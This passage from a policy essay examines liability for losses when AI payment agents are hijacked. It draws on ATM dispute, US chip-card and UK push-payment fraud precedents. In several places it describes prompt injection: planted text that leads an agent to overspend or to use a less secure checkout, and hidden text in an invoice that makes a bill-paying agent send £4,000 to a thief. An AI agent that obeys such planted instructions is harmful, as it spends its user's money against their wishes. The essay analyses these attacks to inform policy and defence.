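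Those penalties could give providers a reason to invest in containment even if no victim sues. According to a summary of the June draft from the Office of Senator Mark Warner (2026), nobody may waive or limit the duties "in any way or by any mechanism", which would make it harder for providers to avoid them through their terms. Agents would have to give users their records, so the kettle buyer would have some evidence. One weakness is that a provider certified by a recognised body would be presumed to have complied. If the certifier's tests were easy to pass, a provider could rely on the certificate in its defence even though its agent was still easy to hijack.

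The bill would not determine who owes the $900 in the kettle buyer's case. As Davis Wright Tremaine points out, it doesn't settle when an agent can bind its user, or how consumers, sellers, platforms and providers should divide losses from unauthorised acts. A penalty paid to the government also wouldn't compensate the victim. And since platforms would have to admit more agents, more purchases could be at risk before anyone had decided who bears the losses.

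At a hearing in June, Representative Bill Foster asked what would happen when an agent's unauthorised action makes a payment go wrong. Paige Pidano Paridon of the Bank Policy Institute, which represents large banks, replied that Congress and regulators should consider the question carefully, according to the Office of Rep. Bill Foster's *AI agents raise new questions around liability and consumer protection* (2026). PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Test the Rules for AI Agents That Move Money* (2026) reports that at a House Financial Services Committee hearing in September, lawmakers pressed the digital-currency company Circle on identity controls for payments that software starts. Such controls would not stop a hijacked agent. The AI AGENT Act is before the Senate Commerce Committee, which could add a rule on losses.

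## What happened when payment losses were moved from one party to another?

Making providers pay for hijackings improves containment only if companies invest more in preventing losses they have to bear. Nobody has tested this with AI agents, but three cases from payment fraud partly test it: disputed cash machine withdrawals in the US and Britain, US chip cards from 2015, and UK bank transfers from 2024.

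### Disputed cash machine withdrawals

In the early 1990s, a US bank had to refund a customer who denied making a cash machine withdrawal, unless it could prove that the customer was responsible. British banks usually refused to give refunds. They insisted that their systems could not be wrong, and told customers who complained that they must be lying or mistaken, or that a friend or relative had robbed them.

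The Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson looked into this in 1992 as an expert for hundreds of customers who were suing British banks. His 1993 paper, *Why Cryptosystems Fail*, drew on interviews with former bank staff and criminals, victims' statements and published reports. He found that most thieves had exploited bad management and simple errors, not weaknesses in the encryption.

In one case, a bank clerk issued an extra card for the account of a woman in Hastings and made 43 withdrawals of £200 each. The bank did not believe her when she complained, and found the thief only because he confessed. Anderson argues that denying every complaint encouraged staff to steal, because they knew they were unlikely to get caught. The denials also left banks without central records of complaints, so they could not monitor fraud properly. In June 1992 a government minister said errors affected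 no more than two in three million transactions. Later revisions raised the figure to one in 34,000, and Anderson guessed it was one in 10,000.

In both countries, thieves defrauded banks by watching people type their PINs and copying account numbers from discarded receipts. The New York bank sent many security staff to the area and caught the culprit. The same fraud worked in England several years later. The bank that lost most kept printing full account numbers on receipts until mid-1992, after Anderson had demonstrated the fraud on television.

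Anderson, in *Liability and Computer Security* (1994), reports that British banks protected PINs with special hardware, while most US banks used ordinary software even though they bore the losses. He concludes that British banks wanted the hardware to point to when fighting customers' claims. US banks had to give refunds anyway, so they generally saw no reason to buy it. In high-risk cities such as New York, they put cameras on cash machines to resolve disputes. False claims cost the average US bank only about $15,000 a year.

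Liability therefore seems to have affected what kind of security banks bought, which may matter more than how much they spent. Anderson's *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001) goes further, stating that US banks spent less on security than British banks and suffered much less fraud. It cites his 1993 survey, which describes individual cases but doesn't give comparable fraud rates for the two countries. The liability explanation also came after the facts were known. Anderson recalls in *Security Economics* (2012) that the low US spending puzzled him until the economist Hal Varian suggested that the law had shielded British banks and made them careless.

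His evidence came largely from complaints and lawsuits, he was advising one side, and the two countries' banks and criminals differed in many other ways, so nobody can use it to calculate how much fraud the US refund rule prevented. It is much better evidence that a bank that disbelieves its customers can fail to notice its own staff stealing from them.

### The chip card deadline

US card networks announced in 2011 and 2012 that they would change who bore the losses from counterfeit cards, starting October 1, 2015. Until then, the card issuer had generally borne them. Under the new rule, the merchant bore the loss if the issuer had put a chip in the card but the merchant had no terminal to read it. The issuer still bore it if both had adopted chips or neither had. A chip produces a new code for each payment, which makes a chip card harder to copy from stolen data than a magnetic-stripe card.

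The rule probably sped up adoption. In *Did Card-Present Fraud Rates Decline in the United States*, a Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City study, Hayashi (2025) finds that payments using both a chip card and a chip terminal made up less than 5% of in-person card payments in 2015, but nearly 90% for credit cards and ordinary debit cards by 2022. Some merchants were slow to switch, and in 2018 only about two-thirds of US merchant locations could accept chip cards, according to PaymentsJournal.

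PYMNTS's *Mastercard Says Fraud Costs Dropped 54% Since (EMV) October 2015* reports that counterfeit fraud costs fell by 54% in a year at retailers that had finished or nearly finished switching to chip (EMV) technology. But a criminal with a fake card could still use it at a shop that had not switched.

Hayashi's national debit card figures are less impressive. They separate the Visa, Mastercard and Discover networks, where customers traditionally signed for purchases, from networks such as STAR and NYCE, where customers traditionally entered a PIN.

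| Fraud per $100 of in-person debit payments | 2015 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfeit cards, Visa, Mastercard and Discover | 9.0 cents | 9.1 cents |
| Counterfeit cards, PIN networks | 3.2 cents | 1.7 cents |
| Lost or stolen cards, Visa, Mastercard and Discover | 1.6 cents | 4.5 cents |
| Lost or stolen cards, PIN networks | 1.1 cents | 1.6 cents |

On the Visa, Mastercard and Discover networks, counterfeit fraud fell to 6.6 cents in 2017 and then rose again. Hayashi suspects that criminals were stealing card data with hidden devices and making copies with deliberately damaged chips. A terminal that cannot read the chip may use the magnetic stripe instead. Stolen cards were also easy to use on these networks, because they generally did not require a PIN and stopped requiring a signature in 2018.

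The rule moved fraud losses to merchants. Hayashi, Markiewicz and Minhas (2018) found that merchants bore a significantly higher share after the deadline. By 2021, merchants on the Visa, Mastercard and Discover networks were losing 7.9 cents per $100 of in-person debit payments, compared with 4.3 cents for issuers. Cardholders' losses had risen to 2.5 cents even though their legal protection had not changed, and Hayashi could not establish why.

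In several countries that adopted chips earlier, criminals moved online, where a chip offers no protection. Many people expected the same in the US, and American Banker's *EMV's proving its mettle in counterfeit reduction* describes such a shift. But Hayashi (2025), in *Card-Not-Present Fraud Rates in the United States*, finds no sudden jump. On the Visa, Mastercard and Discover networks, online debit fraud was already rising before the deadline, from 14.3 cents per $100 in 2013 to 16.9 cents in 2015, and it rose by about another four cents over the next four years. Online debit payments on those networks also grew fivefold between 2011 and 2021, to $1.8 trillion, so total online losses would have risen a great deal even at a constant fraud rate. Criminals may have had little reason to move online, since they could still use fake and stolen cards in shops.

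The deadline applied to nearly every merchant at once, apart from petrol stations, so no similar group kept the old rule. Hayashi's figures also cover only debit cards, end in 2021 and rely on an assumption about how payments were split between shops and the internet. Counterfeit fraud might have grown much more without chips. The figures support the claim that liability can get companies to install a particular technology, but they don't show how much fraud it prevented.

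### Refunds for deceived bank customers in the UK

In authorised push payment (APP) fraud, a fraudster tricks someone into making a bank transfer. The UK's ordinary refund rules do not cover the loss, because the victim authorised the payment. Many large banks reimbursed victims under a voluntary code. In 2023, the code's members returned 68% of the money their customers lost to APP fraud, while most other payment firms returned far less.

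Since October 2024, reimbursement has been compulsory. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026) sets out the main rules:

- The scheme protects individuals, very small businesses and small charities that pay from one UK account to another through Faster Payments or CHAPS, two UK systems for quick bank transfers.
- The victim's bank must usually refund the loss within five business days, up to £85,000 per claim. It may deduct up to £100.
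- The bank that received the money pays half of the refund.
- A bank can refuse a customer who did not take enough care, for instance by ignoring a relevant warning. It cannot do so if the customer was vulnerable in a way that made the fraud harder to resist.

Payments abroad, payments to cryptocurrency exchanges and ordinary disputes about goods fall outside the scheme.

The equal split gave receiving banks a reason to look for thieves among their own customers, because they had generally paid nothing before the scheme. Frontier Economics collected data from 23 payment firms that handle 95% of Faster Payments, and compared April to December 2023 with the scheme's first year. APP fraud fell by about 21%, or £73 million a year. Reimbursement rose from 54% to 65% of losses. The Payment Systems Regulator (2026), which commissioned the evaluation, reports a rate of 88% over the first 18 months,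 but that figure excludes claims banks judged ineligible.

The scheme began everywhere at once, so this comparison has no control group either. Frontier Economics instead looked at which firms improved. The five firms with the highest rates of incoming fraud cut those rates by between 52% and 94%, while the five with the lowest cut theirs by at most 23%. One firm that had not belonged to the voluntary code said its potential losses had prompted a review by its chief executive. It then introduced new fraud detection models and started holding risky payments, and its losses were about 50% below its forecast.

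The pattern is suggestive, but firms with unusually bad figures tend to improve anyway, and those with the weakest controls had the most room to catch up. The interviews are more persuasive because firms said they had invested to avoid paying refunds, though they had a reason to tell the regulator's evaluators that they had responded well.

Banks dispute that fraud is falling. Their trade association, UK Finance (2026), reports that APP fraud rose by 19% in 2025. Much of the disagreement comes from how the two sources date frauds. Frontier Economics used the payment date and counted only frauds that victims reported within six months, so it missed many slow investment scams. UK Finance uses the date when banks close a claim, so its 2025 total includes frauds from before the scheme. That total also includes business and international payments.

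The newest figures make the fall look less secure. Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026) reports that APP losses rose 22% from a year earlier to £316 million in the first half of 2026, while unauthorised fraud fell by 2%. Victims of investment scams may take 18 months on average to report them, so some of these losses could still come from scams that predate the scheme. That explanation will become less convincing if the rise continues.

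Some criminals may also have moved to payments the scheme does not cover. Losses on international transfers rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025. Frontier Economics estimates that the scheme costs payment firms £44 million to £56 million a year, which leaves a net benefit of £17 million to £29 million. If the scheme caused the whole increase in international fraud, and reduced scams that are reported late as much as it reduced others, the net result would be between a £4 million loss and an £8 million gain.

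There is little sign that refunds have made customers careless. Banks rejected only about 2% of claims for lack of caution in the first quarter of 2026, according to the Payment Systems Regulator, though rejections are a poor measure of caution because banks told the evaluators that the standard was hard to apply. In a January 2025 survey, only 24% of consumers knew the scheme existed, and those who did not know about it are unlikely to have taken more risks because of it.

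It is also unclear how many more payments banks are blocking. BriefTea's *UK fraud losses reach £659.5m in six months, up 8%* reports that banks stopped £810.5 million of unauthorised fraud in the first half of 2026, but that figure excludes APP fraud.

### Would the same thing happen with AI agents?

Merchants facing the 2015 deadline knew they needed to buy chip terminals. Providers have no comparable product to buy that stops prompt injection, but some containment measures are nearly as definite. For example, a card network could require wallets to enforce signed spending limits and make the wallet operator cover the loss if its wallet released $900 against a $100 limit. Nobody would then have to argue about whether the operator had been careless.

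Attackers would look for a less secure way to pay, equivalent to the magnetic stripe on cards. If agents can still type a card number into an ordinary checkout, planted text can send them to a shop that does not use mandates. The rule would need to cover those purchases too, perhaps by making the provider pay when its agent bypasses an available mandate system.

Even a known security measure may spread slowly if it inconveniences customers. 3D Secure, the identity check that lets merchants pass online fraud losses to the card issuer, is much less common in the US than in Europe, possibly because merchants fear losing sales. An agent provider might similarly accept some hijacking losses to avoid interrupting its users.

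The UK scheme is a closer comparison to prompt injection than chip cards are, because no bank can prevent every deception. Banks still bought partial protections once they had to reimburse victims. But the scheme put losses on regulated companies that already monitored payments, whereas some agent providers are start-ups with little money. UK Finance also complains that only banks reimburse victims, although most scams begin online or through telecoms channels. None of the three episodes made a software company pay for its users' losses, so they are only indirect evidence of how agent providers would respond.

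The cash machine cases give reason to worry about the banks' new terms and about signed mandates. A bank that treats everything an agent does as authorised has less reason to investigate complaints. If a valid signature is enough to win a dispute, providers may spend money on better signatures and neglect the controls that would stop a bad purchase. These incentives are another reason to believe the user when a provider cannot produce its agent's records.

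It is unclear whether the UK scheme covers hijacked agents. Suppose a freelancer lets an agent pay bills from their bank account, and hidden text in an invoice makes it send £4,000 to a thief. Frontier Economics defines an APP scam as one in which someone manipulates, deceives or persuades a consumer into authorising a payment. The freelancer never saw the text, so the bank could argue that nobody deceived them. The freelancer could reply that the thief deceived them through their agent, and that the money did not go to the person they meant to pay.

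If the bank wins that argument, the freelancer could claim that the payment was unauthorised and ask for an ordinary refund. But the bank might answer that the freelancer authorised it in advance by letting the agent pay bills. The freelancer could then be refused the money on both grounds, even though a person who read a false invoice and made the same transfer would probably get it back. The regulator could close this gap by treating deception of a customer's agent as deception of the customer. It would also have to decide whether a customer has ignored a bank's warning if only the agent saw it.
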